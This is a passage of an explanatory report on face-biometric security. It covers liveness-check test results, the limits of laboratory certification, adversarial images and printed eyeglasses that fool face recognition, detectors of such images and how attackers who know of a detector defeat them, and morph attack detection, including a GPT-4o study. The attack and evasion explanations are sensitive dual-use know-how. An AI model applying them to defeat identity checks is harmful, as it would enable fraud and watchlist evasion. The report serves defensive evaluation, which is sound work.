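| 2025 | P9 (passive) | Paravision | 1.7% | under 0.5% |

Paravision's 2024 result shows how much depends on the threshold. Its system had the lowest combined error of any passive system but narrowly failed the 3% limit on misses. In Biometric Update's *Paravision builds on RIVTD success with Liveness 2.0 release*, the company concedes that the threshold it recommended may have favoured usability too much. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that ID R&D's system met the false alarm limit on both Android phones but not on the iPhone 14.

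In 2025, three of the six active systems met at least the threshold for misses, compared with one of the twelve passive ones, so a bank choosing at random would still have been safer with an active check. The passive systems were also tested on existing pictures again, so their results leave out the failures that occur when customers take their own. Paravision sees its result as evidence that passive checks are no longer the weaker option, which is true of its own system but not of the passive systems as a group.

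A system that stops the most elaborate attacks may still miss simpler ones. The company Aware entered one active and one passive system, and Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that the passive system blocked every attack in class C, the most elaborate class. It still missed too many attacks overall to meet the threshold, so those it missed must have come from the simpler classes.

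Results again varied with the phone and the user's age in 2025, although the evidence comes from the companies. Identy.io puts its system's false alarms at 3.4% on Android and about 6% on the iPhone, so the system missed the threshold only because of its iPhone result. Paravision (2026) says DHS found higher error rates among older users for some active systems. Paravision competes with those systems, but the finding agrees with the 2024 results.

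DHS planned to accept entries from December 2026 for the next liveness round and a new deepfake category. It intends to name the companies from the third rally onwards.

### What a laboratory's letter establishes

Banks often choose a liveness check because its vendor has a letter from a commercial laboratory confirming that it was tested under the ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard. A bank that had seen only these letters would not expect the DHS results to vary so widely. The standard specifies how to run and report a test but sets no pass mark, so each laboratory or certification scheme chooses its own.

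iBeta, a laboratory in Colorado, tests many of these products. In iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, a public list, the entries for the summer of 2026 show a false alarm limit of 15%. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* complains that such a letter confirms zero misses within that loose limit without giving the actual false alarm rate. Paravision has an obvious reason to prefer the test in which it did so well, but it is right about this. ID R&D's 2024 result, with no misses and 8.5% false alarms, would fit comfortably within a 15% limit, and DHS counted it as a failure on usability. A bank can't work out from a pass at a strict threshold how many attacks the same detector would miss at the looser one its customers need.

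A letter also covers very few devices. iBeta's *Facia PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2024) lists one version of Facia's Android software on a OnePlus phone and one version of its iOS software on an iPhone 12 Pro Max. In its *PAD Level 1 Test Report* (2020) for another company, iBeta cautions that a modified system may produce different results. False alarms varied so much among the three phones tested in Maryland that results from two phones are a weak basis for predicting how well the software will work for a bank's customers, who use hundreds of models.

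The number of test subjects may matter even more. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes a test under the standard with 150 attacks and 50 genuine presentations from six subjects. Six people are too few to reveal a difference between age groups. The FIDO Alliance's industry certification scheme increased its number of PAD test subjects from four to ten in 2017, according to the revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). SAIC (2026), the contractor behind the DHS tests, acknowledges that larger tests are expensive. Identy.io's system had no false alarms in its earlier laboratory test but later rejected about 6% of genuine iPhone users in Maryland.

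Identy.io equates laboratory levels 1 and 2 with DHS classes A and B. If that is correct, a level 2 letter provides no evidence of how a product performs against class C attacks, the most sophisticated in the DHS tests.

### What zero misses proves

Suppose a detector's true miss rate is p and a laboratory tries n independent attacks. The probability that the detector catches all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

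(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a liveness check misses none of n attacks, the rule of three in statistics gives 95% confidence only that its true miss rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

In a recent test, the laboratory BixeLab tried 125 sophisticated attacks on software from the company Advance.ai and recorded no misses, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab confirms Advance.ai liveness to Level 3 PAD*. The upper limit on the miss rate is 3 ÷ 125, or 2.4%. A detector with that miss rate would still record no misses in a test of this size about one time in twenty. To support a claim of less than 1%, the laboratory would have needed about 300 attacks with no misses.

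Even 2.4% is optimistic if the attacks were of several types. With five types and 25 attacks each, for example, the limit for any one type would be 3 ÷ 25, or 12%, and an attacker needs only one type that works. The formula also assumes independent trials, but 25 attempts by one tester with the same mask in the same room are closer to one trial repeated than to 25 independent ones. The false alarm rate is also uncertain. BixeLab recorded two false alarms in 50 genuine presentations, both from one person, and the group was too small to show whether that person was unusual or many customers would have the same problem.

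*Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that attacks on an online identity check are cheap and that criminals can repeat them in private. If each independent attempt had a 2.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting in within 30 attempts, so a bank that relies on such a detector also has to limit retries.

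## Detecting images computed to fool the recognition model

Liveness checks look for signs that the face in front of the camera is a copy. An adversarial example may show no such signs, because an attacker can make one by taking an ordinary selfie and altering the file before submitting it. Its effect on the recognition model sets it apart, so many detectors examine the calculations inside that model instead of the picture.

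### A small change that crosses a boundary

Before a face comparison, software finds the face and lines up the eyes and mouth with standard positions, as Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*. A neural network then reduces the face to a vector, the list of numbers that the matcher compares. The matcher often measures how close two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them:

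similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are nearly perpendicular. For a given passport photo, the decision boundary is the set of images whose similarity to it equals the match threshold. This boundary separates accepted images from rejected ones.

The recognition model maps an image x to a vector f(x). An adversarial example is an image x′ that differs from x by at most δ at every pixel, where δ is a limit set by the attacker, but whose vector f(x′) is on the other side of the boundary between a match and a non-match. In impersonation, x shows the attacker, and f(x′) is close enough to the victim's vector to match. In evasion, f(x′) is too far from the vector of the attacker's enrolled photo to match.

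Small computed changes to an image can have large effects because each unit in the network adds up many weighted inputs. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values. Random noise mostly cancels out in the sum, but computed changes can all push it in the same direction.

In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Massoli, Carrara and colleagues measured how often altered photos fooled a leading research model of the time. They paired photos of different people, and the model wrongly accepted 4% of the pairs as matches. They then altered one photo in each pair to bring its vector closer to the other person's, changing no pixel by more than 5 on what appears to be the usual scale of 0 to 255. The model then accepted 93%. Their threshold for a match was too loose for a border gate, which could not accept 4% of strangers. A stricter threshold would probably have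 stopped some of these attacks.

Attacks designed for other image software work less well against face recognition. Many stop once they have changed an image's label, for example from "cat" to "dog". When Massoli and colleagues tried a well-known attack of this kind on pairs of faces, the share of pairs above the threshold fell from 50.5% to 34.9%. A detector tested only on label-changing attacks may therefore be untested against the attacks that matter most for face comparison.

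### Printed eyeglass frames

*Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, showed in 2016 that a person could wear an adversarial pattern. The researchers first altered whole face images digitally. Every attempt fooled the model, and the average change to a pixel of the face was only 1.7 levels. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of about 23 levels per pixel, enough to obscure such a small change. A pattern that has to survive printing and a camera must be much stronger, so people can usually see it. The researchers confined their pattern to eyeglass frames, which covered about 6% of the image.

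Three of the researchers wore the printed frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions. They attacked two models, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Without the frames, both models recognised all three researchers correctly. With the frames on, the researchers evaded recognition in at least 97% of photos in five of the six combinations of wearer and model. In the sixth, they evaded it in 80% of photos, and only after the team enlarged the frames.

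Impersonation was less reliable. The team assigned each wearer a random target for each model. Two of the six impersonations worked in every photo, two in about 88% of photos, and two in about 16%. When a match also had to meet a confidence threshold, the success rates of the middle two fell to 75% and 48%, and those of the weakest two fell to zero. Sharif and colleagues point out that an attack that works one time in six would still put a system at risk if it allows unlimited attempts. A confidence threshold that brings the success rate to zero removes that risk.

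These models chose from a fixed list of people, and the attackers knew exactly how the models worked, but an attack can succeed without either condition. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, a 2025 paper, describes a printed face patch designed using only the output scores of ArcFace, a current recognition model. The patch evaded ArcFace when people wore it.

### Following an image through the network

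Massoli and colleagues built their detector on the idea that an adversarial image takes an unusual path through the network. A photo of Anna should look increasingly like Anna's other photos as it passes from layer to layer. An image of Ben altered to match Anna starts out resembling Ben and has to end up resembling Anna, so it should switch somewhere along the way.

The recognition model in the study has 16 main blocks of layers. The detector averages each block's output over the positions in the image to get a vector, and measures the distance from that vector to a reference point for each of 500 people. The reference point is either the average of the person's vectors or a medoid, the real example that lies most centrally among them. This gives 16 × 500 = 8,000 distances, which describe the image's path through the network. A small second network learns to label each path as natural or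 adversarial. The best version used an LSTM, a type of network that reads its input in order, in this case block by block.

The photos came from VGGFace2, a public collection with about 340 images of each of the 500 people. For each person, the team used ten photos as natural examples and altered ten others. They trained the detector on three label-changing attacks. BIM and MI-FGSM alter the image in many small steps up to a fixed limit, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works. They did not train the detector on the fourth attack, which moves the vector itself.

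The table gives results for the LSTM version that used cosine distance. Each result is an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen natural image. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Aimed at a chosen person | Aimed at any wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.986 | 0.929 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.991 | 0.930 |
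| Carlini-Wagner | 0.904 | 0.599 |
| Vector attack, absent from training | 0.972 | 0.530 |

The detector recognised the unfamiliar attack almost as well as the familiar ones when the attacker chose a particular victim. When any wrong person would do, it was close to guessing, and the best of the other versions of the detector reached only 0.70. Massoli and colleagues suggest that this second kind of attack stops at the nearest boundary, so the image's path stays close to a natural one. The altered photos could still be useful to an attacker, since about 82% of them matched the person the model now took them to show, compared with 20% before the change. They were poor at evasion because the attack stopped as soon as a different person became the closest match, and the share of genuine pairs that the model rejected rose only from 4% to 10%.

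Massoli and colleagues see their results as a step towards a universal detector. A bank would also need to know how many attacks the detector would miss at a given false alarm rate, which cannot be worked out from an AUC alone. Suppose 2% of attacks score below every genuine image and the rest score above all of them. The AUC is 0.98, and at a 1% false alarm rate the detector misses 2% of attacks. If instead 2% of genuine images score above every attack and the rest score below every attack, the AUC is again 0.98, but the detector misses every attack, because a threshold that flags only 1% of genuine images is higher than any attack's score. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would miss about 28% of attacks at that false alarm rate with an AUC of 0.98, and about 94% with an AUC of 0.70.

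All the images also came from the 500 people who supplied the reference points. A bank's new customers would not be among them.

### Twenty distances and a change of database

An earlier detector needed no reference points for individuals. Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran 40,000 ordinary face photos through a recognition model and recorded the average output μ at each layer. For a new image with output φ at some layer, they added up the relative differences over every number in that output:

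distance = Σ |φ − μ| ÷ (|φ| + |μ|)

Dividing by the size of the numbers lets a small output count as much as a large one. The recognition model VGG-Face has 20 such layers, so each image yields 20 distances. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, learned to tell undistorted photos from distorted ones using 10,000 of each.

Goswami and colleagues then tested the detector on two other databases, which is harder and more realistic than testing within one. With VGG-Face, the detector classified over 99% of images correctly on one database but only 84% to 87% on the other. With a smaller recognition model, its accuracy ranged from 68% to 93%. Half the test images were distorted, so even 85% accuracy could mean flagging about 15% of genuine customers. Very bright or dark photos caused many of the false alarms, and they were more common in the database where the detector did worse.

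The distortions in those figures were mostly crude, such as black grid lines across the picture, a black bar over the eyes, or a covered forehead. A reviewer would see them at once. The team also tested two computed attacks that make nearly invisible changes. Its detector beat two earlier ones on both attacks, but by only about three percentage points for one attack on the database with the better photos.

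Goswami and colleagues also tried to repair flagged images by switching off the parts of the recognition model that reacted most strongly to the distortion. On one database, the model recognised 54% of genuine pairs before the distortions, 15% after, and 25% after the repair. The repair recovered only part of the loss, so for now a flagged image still requires a new photo.

### Detecting a pattern that someone wears

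A worn pattern covers only part of the image but has to influence the model's answer strongly. SentiNet, a detector that Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino published in 2020, therefore finds the region that most influenced the answer, copies it onto other images, and checks whether the model gives the same answer for them. Ordinary glasses copied onto other faces should rarely cause the model to identify them as the original wearer, but glasses computed to impersonate someone may repeatedly produce a match with that person. The method should detect impersonation better than evasion, because a pattern for evasion doesn't have to make the model give every face the same identity.

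Detectors of this kind rely on the pattern being confined to a small region. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tests several patch defences against clothes covered in an adversarial pattern, and one set of clothes defeats them in both digital images and the physical world. The attacked software detects people rather than recognising faces, but a patterned scarf or mask could cause the same problem for a face system.

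A liveness check may catch a pattern that someone wears and that the matcher would accept. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide from face recognition, finds that anti-spoofing checks limit how well flat accessories work, and that these accessories are also less effective against commercial systems.

Published progress since 2019 is easier to find for attacks than for detectors. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes adversarial faces that fooled Amazon's commercial recognition service. Detectors may have improved too, but a bank would need to know their miss rates at a fixed false alarm rate, measured on faces absent from training and against an attacker trying to evade them.

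### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detectors they took from seven recent papers. They considered three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that a detector exists, the second knows how the defender built it but has no access to the finished detector, and the third knows everything about it. Most developers had tested their detectors only against the first kind, often with weak attacks.

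One of the ten, like Massoli and colleagues' detector, reads the inner layers of the recognition network. It caught 99% of simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger attack, still without trying to avoid detection, and the detector caught 81% while flagging 28% of natural images. Finally, they searched for images that would fool both the recognition network and the detector, and succeeded completely. These images needed about a third more distortion than before, but people still couldn't tell them from the originals.

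A detector is another function of the image, so an attacker who can calculate how small changes to the image affect the detector's score can look for an image that fools both the detector and the recognition model. Keeping the detector secret gives limited protection. In a further test, the attackers trained their own copy of the detector on different data and attacked the copy. Between 84% and 98% of the resulting images also fooled the original, depending on how much distortion the attackers allowed.

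Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. One used a statistical difference between natural and adversarial pictures of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which were almost always exactly black in the natural images and which the attacks had made slightly lighter. The method found no difference in colour photos. Another detector was based on the assumption that adversarial images look less typical than natural ones, but 80% of adversarial colour photos looked more typical than the originals.

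A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested still caught 60% of the images from their first attack tailored to it. They then changed the function that the attack optimized, and the new attack evaded the detector. A developer who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

These experiments used digits and small photos of everyday objects, so they don't give error rates for faces. Massoli and colleagues knew of these results and chose their method partly because other detectors that compare an image with training data had resisted attacks better. To evade their detector, an attacker would have to keep the path plausible at 16 blocks at once, which may be harder. But they didn't test such an attacker, so their AUCs measure how well the method detects attacks by people who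 are unaware of it. When researchers have designed attacks to fool a detector as well as the model, the detector hasn't protected the system. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) computed digital eyeglass patterns that fooled both a face model and a detector.

Attackers may have to guess how a bank's software crops and aligns a face before recognising it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) finds that attacks weaken substantially when the target finds faces with different software from the attacker's. In the most extreme case, the measured effect on the face vector changed sign. Laboratory success rates can therefore overstate the danger to a particular bank, and laboratory detection rates can also overstate its protection.

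### Why robust detection is almost as hard as robust recognition

A detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image, not work out whom it really shows, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that this gives it only a limited advantage. Anyone who has a detector that resists all changes up to size e can use it to build a classifier that resists all changes up to size e/2.

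Suppose the combined system either names the person in an image or rejects the image. It is robust at distance e for Anna's photo x if it names Anna when shown x itself and, for every image within distance e of x, either names Anna or rejects. Now an attacker changes x by at most e/2 to produce x′. The new classifier works in two steps:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts the image, give the name it gives.
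2. If it rejects x′, search all images within e/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and give that image's name.

The search must succeed, because Anna's original photo, x, is within e/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds another image first, that image is also within e/2 of x′, so it is at most e/2 + e/2 = e from x. Since the detector accepted that image, it must have labeled it Anna. The classifier is therefore correct whichever image the search finds. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

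Tramèr uses the result to check whether published claims are plausible. After years of work on robust classifiers, researchers had a good idea of what was achievable. One detector's results implied a classifier that would stay correct on 75% of images under a given amount of change, when the best known classifier managed 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any in existence, although none of their developers had claimed such a breakthrough. One developer had allowed changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could turn a 3 into an 8, which no detector could be expected to notice. Most of the developers had tested their detectors against a few fixed attacks and treated the results as performance against all attacks.

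Robust detectors may still be possible, since the proof shows only that a very good one would imply a surprisingly good classifier. No one could run that classifier in practice, because searching every image near x′ would take far too long. The detectors' results would be less suspicious if unlimited computing time during recognition made classifiers much more robust. Tramèr doubts that it would, because the available evidence suggests that the shortage is of training data. The factor of two is also a real gain for the defender, who can detect changes twice as large as those the classifier can correct.

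The theorem doesn't cover worn patterns, because its proof adds two distances together, and the usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, can't be added in the way the proof requires. The theorem also can't be used to check an AUC alone, which doesn't fix a pair of error rates, so it neither supports nor undermines Massoli and colleagues' figures. It doesn't rule out a detector that stops unskilled attackers, which may be enough for a bank.

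It also allows for a detector that includes a person. Tramèr treats human sight as the existing example of a classifier that resists small changes, so software and a person together could plausibly detect attacks that the software misses. To contribute that ability, though, the person has to judge whose face it is, which is a different task from looking for traces of tampering.

### What a reviewer can see

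People are poor at finding the traces these alterations leave in face images. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), each crowd worker saw one unaltered and one heavily altered face as examples, then judged ten faces as altered, unaltered or impossible to tell. Eleven workers judged every image, and the majority's answer decided the result.

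| Strength of the attack | Attack success | Majority verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 47% |
| 12 | 85% | 47% |
| 14 | 92% | 56% |
| 16 | 96% | 64% |
| 18 | 99% | 61% |

Even with the attack at its strongest setting, a majority vote of eleven people was wrong on about four images in ten, and few banks would assign eleven reviewers to one selfie. The workers weren't trained, and the study doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so a specialist with a magnified image might do better. But when a weaker attack was used, which still fooled the model three times in four, the majority was right on fewer than half the images.

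A more robust recognition model might make the reviewer's task easier. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that visible flaws appear in images made to fool a robust network reliably. The study used pictures of everyday objects, but the reasoning should also apply to faces, because an attacker has to make stronger changes when faint ones don't affect the model.

If Ben makes invisible changes to his selfie so that the software matches it to Anna's identity card, the selfie still looks like Ben. A reviewer who searches it for smudges will find nothing, but may notice that it shows somebody else by comparing it with the card. Review of adversarial examples should therefore include a fresh comparison of the two faces, with the software's match score hidden. People make mistakes in such comparisons, and an attacker could choose a victim who looks similar, but the computed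 change doesn't make those mistakes more likely.

Evasion gives a reviewer less to compare than impersonation does. If a banned gambler's altered photo matches nobody on the casino's list, the system won't send it to a reviewer. To catch the gambler, a reviewer would have to compare every visitor with every person on the list, which is the job the casino bought the software to do.

### Would an attendant notice the glasses?

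Sharif and colleagues tested how well people can spot worn adversarial patterns in a 2018 paper that also introduced a new way to generate adversarial frames. They showed each of 301 people 15 real and 15 adversarial frame designs and asked which ones an algorithm had produced. Participants wrongly flagged 39% of the real designs. They accepted as real 34% of the printed designs from the 2016 method and 45% of those from the new one. The new designs also raised the average success rate of impersonation from 31% to 70%.

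An attendant could find artificial designs harder or easier to spot than the study's participants did. They could be harder to spot because the participants knew that some designs were artificial and were looking for them, whereas an attendant may assume that a traveller in garish glasses just likes them. They could be easier to spot because an attendant sees printed paper stuck to a real pair of frames at close range, whereas the study showed flat colour patterns. A sensible attacker would choose from the most convincing 14% of the printed designs, which passed as real at least 60% of the time, about as often as the better half of the genuine ones.

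The attendant can defeat the attack without recognising the pattern, by asking everybody to take off their glasses. An app can give the same instruction, but it then needs software to check that the user has complied.

An attendant can't see some wearable attacks. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small wearable device that shines infrared light on the face. The camera records this light, but people nearby can't see it. A reviewer looking at the recorded picture might therefore be better able to detect this attack than an attendant looking at the person.

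### How often it happens

Nobody appears to publish a count of adversarial examples used against working face recognition systems. The evidence comes almost entirely from researchers attacking their own models or commercial services. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) examined studies of adversarial glasses, hats and clothing and concluded that their physical tests were too limited to support general claims. For example, a 2016 test of adversarial glasses used three wearers in one room.

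Real attacks of this kind may well be rare, since using a stolen photo or a face-swapped video requires less expertise. But successful ones would be hard to count, because someone who evades a watchlist produces no match and so leaves no record of an incident. Even a person who is stopped can blame a software error. Sharif and colleagues give this deniability as one reason to study inconspicuous attacks.

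Because adversarial selfies are rare, most of the cases sent to human reviewers will be false alarms. Suppose one selfie in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of them with a 1% false alarm rate, which is probably generous. Out of a million selfies, the detector flags 90 of the 100 attacks along with 9,999 genuine selfies, so only about one flag in 112 is correct. A reviewer who looks for visible signs of tampering will find none in nearly all of the flagged images, including most of the real attacks, and will soon start releasing everything. Asking each flagged customer to come in for a supervised photo would work better, because the altered file would never reach the matcher, but about 10,000 genuine customers would have to come in too.

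## Morphed passport photos: software and 469 identity professionals at the same task

Adversarial selfies are hard to find outside laboratories, but morphs have appeared in real passports. In 2018 a member of a German activist group obtained a passport with a photo that blended in the face of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. In November 2022 a deputy commander of Slovenia's airport police reported that the country had detected more than 40 morphing cases since 2020. NIST lists both examples in a presentation on detecting morphs. According to Ngan and Grother, ordinary border and immigration work exposed the known cases, and nobody knows how many other morphs are in circulation.

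### One photo, two travellers

Suppose the police are looking for Dana but not for Clara, who looks rather like her. Clara applies for a passport using a morph of their two portraits, receives one in her own name, and gives it to Dana. The women could also share the passport by posting it to each other.

The classic way to make a morph relies on landmarks. A program marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth on both portraits, divides each face into triangles between the points, and stretches the triangles until the features line up. It then blends the colours pixel by pixel:

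M = (1 − α) × A + α × B

Here A and B are the aligned portraits and α is the share that comes from B, usually 0.5. Newer programs use generative networks, including the diffusion models behind many image generators, to create a face that resembles both people.

A simplified calculation shows why both women can match the photo. Suppose the vectors that a matcher computes for Clara and Dana are 70° apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.34. If the morph's vector fell exactly halfway between them, it would be 35° from each, a similarity of 0.82. A matcher with a threshold of 0.5 would tell the two women apart and still match both of them to the passport. Even if their vectors were at right angles, the morph would score 0.71 with each. Real morphs don't fall exactly halfway, but they only need to score above the threshold with both women.

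Biometric Update reports that NIST's Mei Ngan showed results for matchers from five leading developers at a workshop in May 2026. Over seven years, the matchers' miss rates on ordinary photos had fallen markedly, but their vulnerability to morphs had barely changed. NIST hopes that work on telling twins apart will help, since a matcher that can separate twins responds to small differences in identity and might also separate Dana from a blend of Dana and Clara.

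### Looking for traces in one photo

A single-image detector (S-MAD) has only the suspect photo, so it looks for traces of blending. Landmark morphs may have a double outline around the iris, a smeared nostril, or inconsistent skin texture. Some detectors describe texture numerically, for example by recording whether each pixel is lighter or darker than its neighbours, and a classifier learns which patterns are typical of morphs. Others examine the faint noise that a camera's sensor leaves in every photo, which blending disturbs.

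These marks depend on the program that made the morph, and an attacker can remove many of them. Retouching removes the double outlines. Printing and scanning a photo hides finer traces, and many passport offices scan photos themselves because they accept paper prints by post. Ngan and colleagues found that most detectors in NIST's 2020 test flagged most of the scanned photos, including the genuine ones.

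Researchers were still studying this weakness in October 2026. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) measures how printing and scanning affect single-image detectors. It uses the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. That threshold is set separately for each detector, morphing method and way of copying the photo. A passport office has to choose its threshold in advance, without knowing which method an attacker will use, so it should expect worse results than an equal error rate suggests.

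Training detectors on imitations of the traces left by morphing programs can make them less dependent on particular programs. Marija Ivanovska of the University of Ljubljana described such a detector, SelfMAD, at the May 2026 workshop. Her team simulates the flaws found in morphs without making any morphs, and found that this improved detection of unfamiliar and high-quality morphs, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

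### Comparing the passport with the traveller

A differential detector (D-MAD) also uses a photo that the agency trusts, such as one just taken at a border gate. Many of these detectors turn both photos into vectors with a face recognition network and subtract one vector from the other. The difference reflects age, lighting and expression, and also the second person's face if the passport photo is a morph. A classifier trained on labelled pairs uses this difference to tell morphs from genuine photos.

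Other detectors try to undo the blend, which is called demorphing. Suppose the passport photo M is an equal blend of the traveller's live photo L and a hidden portrait R. Then M = ½L + ½R, which rearranges to:

R = 2M − L

If the passport photo is genuine, M and L show the same person, and so does the reconstructed R. If Dana is standing at the gate with the morph, R should look like Clara. In practice, the live photo differs in lighting and pose from the portrait used in the morph, so simple subtraction would produce a garbled image. Researchers therefore train networks to do the reconstruction. NIST has added a demorphing track to its tests.

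D-MAD generalises better because a useful morph must contain two identities, whichever program made it. Retouching and printing can hide a double iris, but the photo still blends two people. Giving Dana a larger share of the blend would make her more likely to pass the gate, but the photo would then look less like Clara when she applied for the passport.

Differential detectors can still mistake an old photo for a morph, and a morph of two relatives who look very alike contains less evidence of a second identity. These detectors also need a trusted photo. A border gate can take one, and a passport office may have earlier photos of someone renewing a passport, but it has no reliable photo to compare with the two prints a first-time applicant posts. S-MAD is therefore often the only software available at the stage where stopping a morph would do the most good.

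Border gates that record a short video give the detection software more images to analyze, and it can give less weight to blurred frames or leave them out. A 2026 competition on this kind of detection drew 24 valid entries. Nicolò Di Domenico of the University of Bologna called the results promising but said the field needs larger datasets.

### How much the best detectors catch

NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing public test, compares detectors in its main results table at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which is stricter than the 1% in most published figures. The morphs range from crude blends made on a website to high-quality ones made by hand. NIST added a new algorithm from the German security company secunet to the results on 9 January 2026, and has since added two diffusion-based morphing methods to its datasets.

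secunet has published its own account of how its differential detector did in the NIST test. On high-quality morphs made by hand, the detector caught 82% at a false alarm rate of about 1% and 94% at about 4%. That is better than the roughly 72% that Ngan gave in May 2026 for a leading detector, but the company chose which category to report. Detectors do better on poor morphs. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that the best algorithms are approaching 2% for both misses and false alarms on low-quality ones.

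The EU's iMARS research project set its own targets and reported in 2024 that its detectors had met them on the University of Bologna's benchmarks. According to Biometric Update's *Morph attack assessment platform image quality research results encouraging*, the single-image target was a miss rate of at most 10% with a false-alarm rate below 8%. The table lists these figures alongside the 2020 results.

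| Detectors | Morphs in the test | False alarm rate | Morphs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most S-MAD, NIST 2020 | all types | 1% | under 12% |
| Best D-MAD, NIST 2020 | six datasets | 10% | 84% or more |
| iMARS S-MAD, 2024 | Bologna benchmarks | under 8% | at least 90% |
| iMARS D-MAD, 2024 | Bologna benchmarks | 6% or less | over 90% |
| Leading D-MAD, May 2026 | NIST's tests | 1% | about 72% |
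| secunet D-MAD | handmade, high quality | about 1% | 82% |
| secunet D-MAD | handmade, high quality | about 4% | 94% |

The iMARS single-image result is a big improvement since 2020 if it holds for unfamiliar morphs, but Ngan said in 2026 that such detectors still struggle with new types. Its false alarms would also be hard to manage. An office that received 10,000 photos a day would have to investigate up to 800 genuine ones.

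Ngan suggests that agencies start by running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards. Travellers would not have to wait, and agencies would learn how common morphs are. Biometric Update's *Better policy not just innovation will protect against biometric morph attacks* reports a more optimistic view from a panellist named Neisse, who had worked with the EU border agency Frontex. He argues that detectors may still help border guards even if their error rates appear too high. Whether he is right depends partly on how well the guards detect morphs without the software.

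### A general-purpose model looks at the same pairs

Most differential detectors learn from labelled morphs, which are scarce because privacy rules restrict the sharing of face photos. In *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Ramachandra and Li (2026) instead used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model released in 2024, without further training. They gave it pairs of photos and asked whether the second was a morph.

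The researchers had GPT-4o write 50 versions of the instructions and tried each on photos of 10 people. They ranked the versions with a score that penalised a missed morph three times as heavily as a false alarm, then tested the top-ranked version on photos of 40 other people. The test included one genuine pair and three morphs per person, made with landmarks, a generative adversarial network, and a diffusion model. The researchers showed the model every pair three times and counted the pair as a morph if the model called it one at least once.

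The model missed 23 of the 40 landmark morphs and none of the other 80, and it raised no false alarms on the 40 genuine pairs. With instructions written by people, it missed 84 of the 120 morphs instead of 23. Two agencies that bought the same model could therefore get very different protection depending on the instructions they wrote.

Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told the May workshop that diffusion morphs are the hardest to detect, yet GPT-4o caught all of them and missed more than half of the landmark morphs, which are made by the oldest method. This may be because the winning instructions were to look for unnatural transitions, blending artefacts and uneven texture, and a careful landmark morph keeps much of the real skin texture from the original photos. Ramachandra and Li think the model needs to make more use of the difference in identity between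 the suspect photo and the trusted one. They never tested it without the trusted photo, so it isn't clear how much the comparison helped.

A much simpler method did almost as well. The researchers took an image encoder not trained on morphs, measured the distance between its vectors for the two photos in each pair, and flagged the pair if the distance exceeded a fixed limit. This method missed 25% of the morphs and GPT-4o missed 19%, both without false alarms. But with only 40 genuine pairs, either method's true false alarm rate could be as high as 7.5% at 95% confidence.

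GPT-4o is well behind the multimodal models of late 2026, so its misses don't show what current models could do. Sending passport photos to an outside company may be the bigger obstacle. The researchers could use only one dataset, because the terms of the others did not allow them to send the faces to an external service.

### 469 professionals and 103 students

Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, gave both detection tasks to border guards, passport and visa staff, document examiners and face comparison experts from more than 40 countries. Of these professionals, 469 completed the test with pairs of photos and 410 the test with single photos. The team also had 103 students with no experience in the field judge the pairs.

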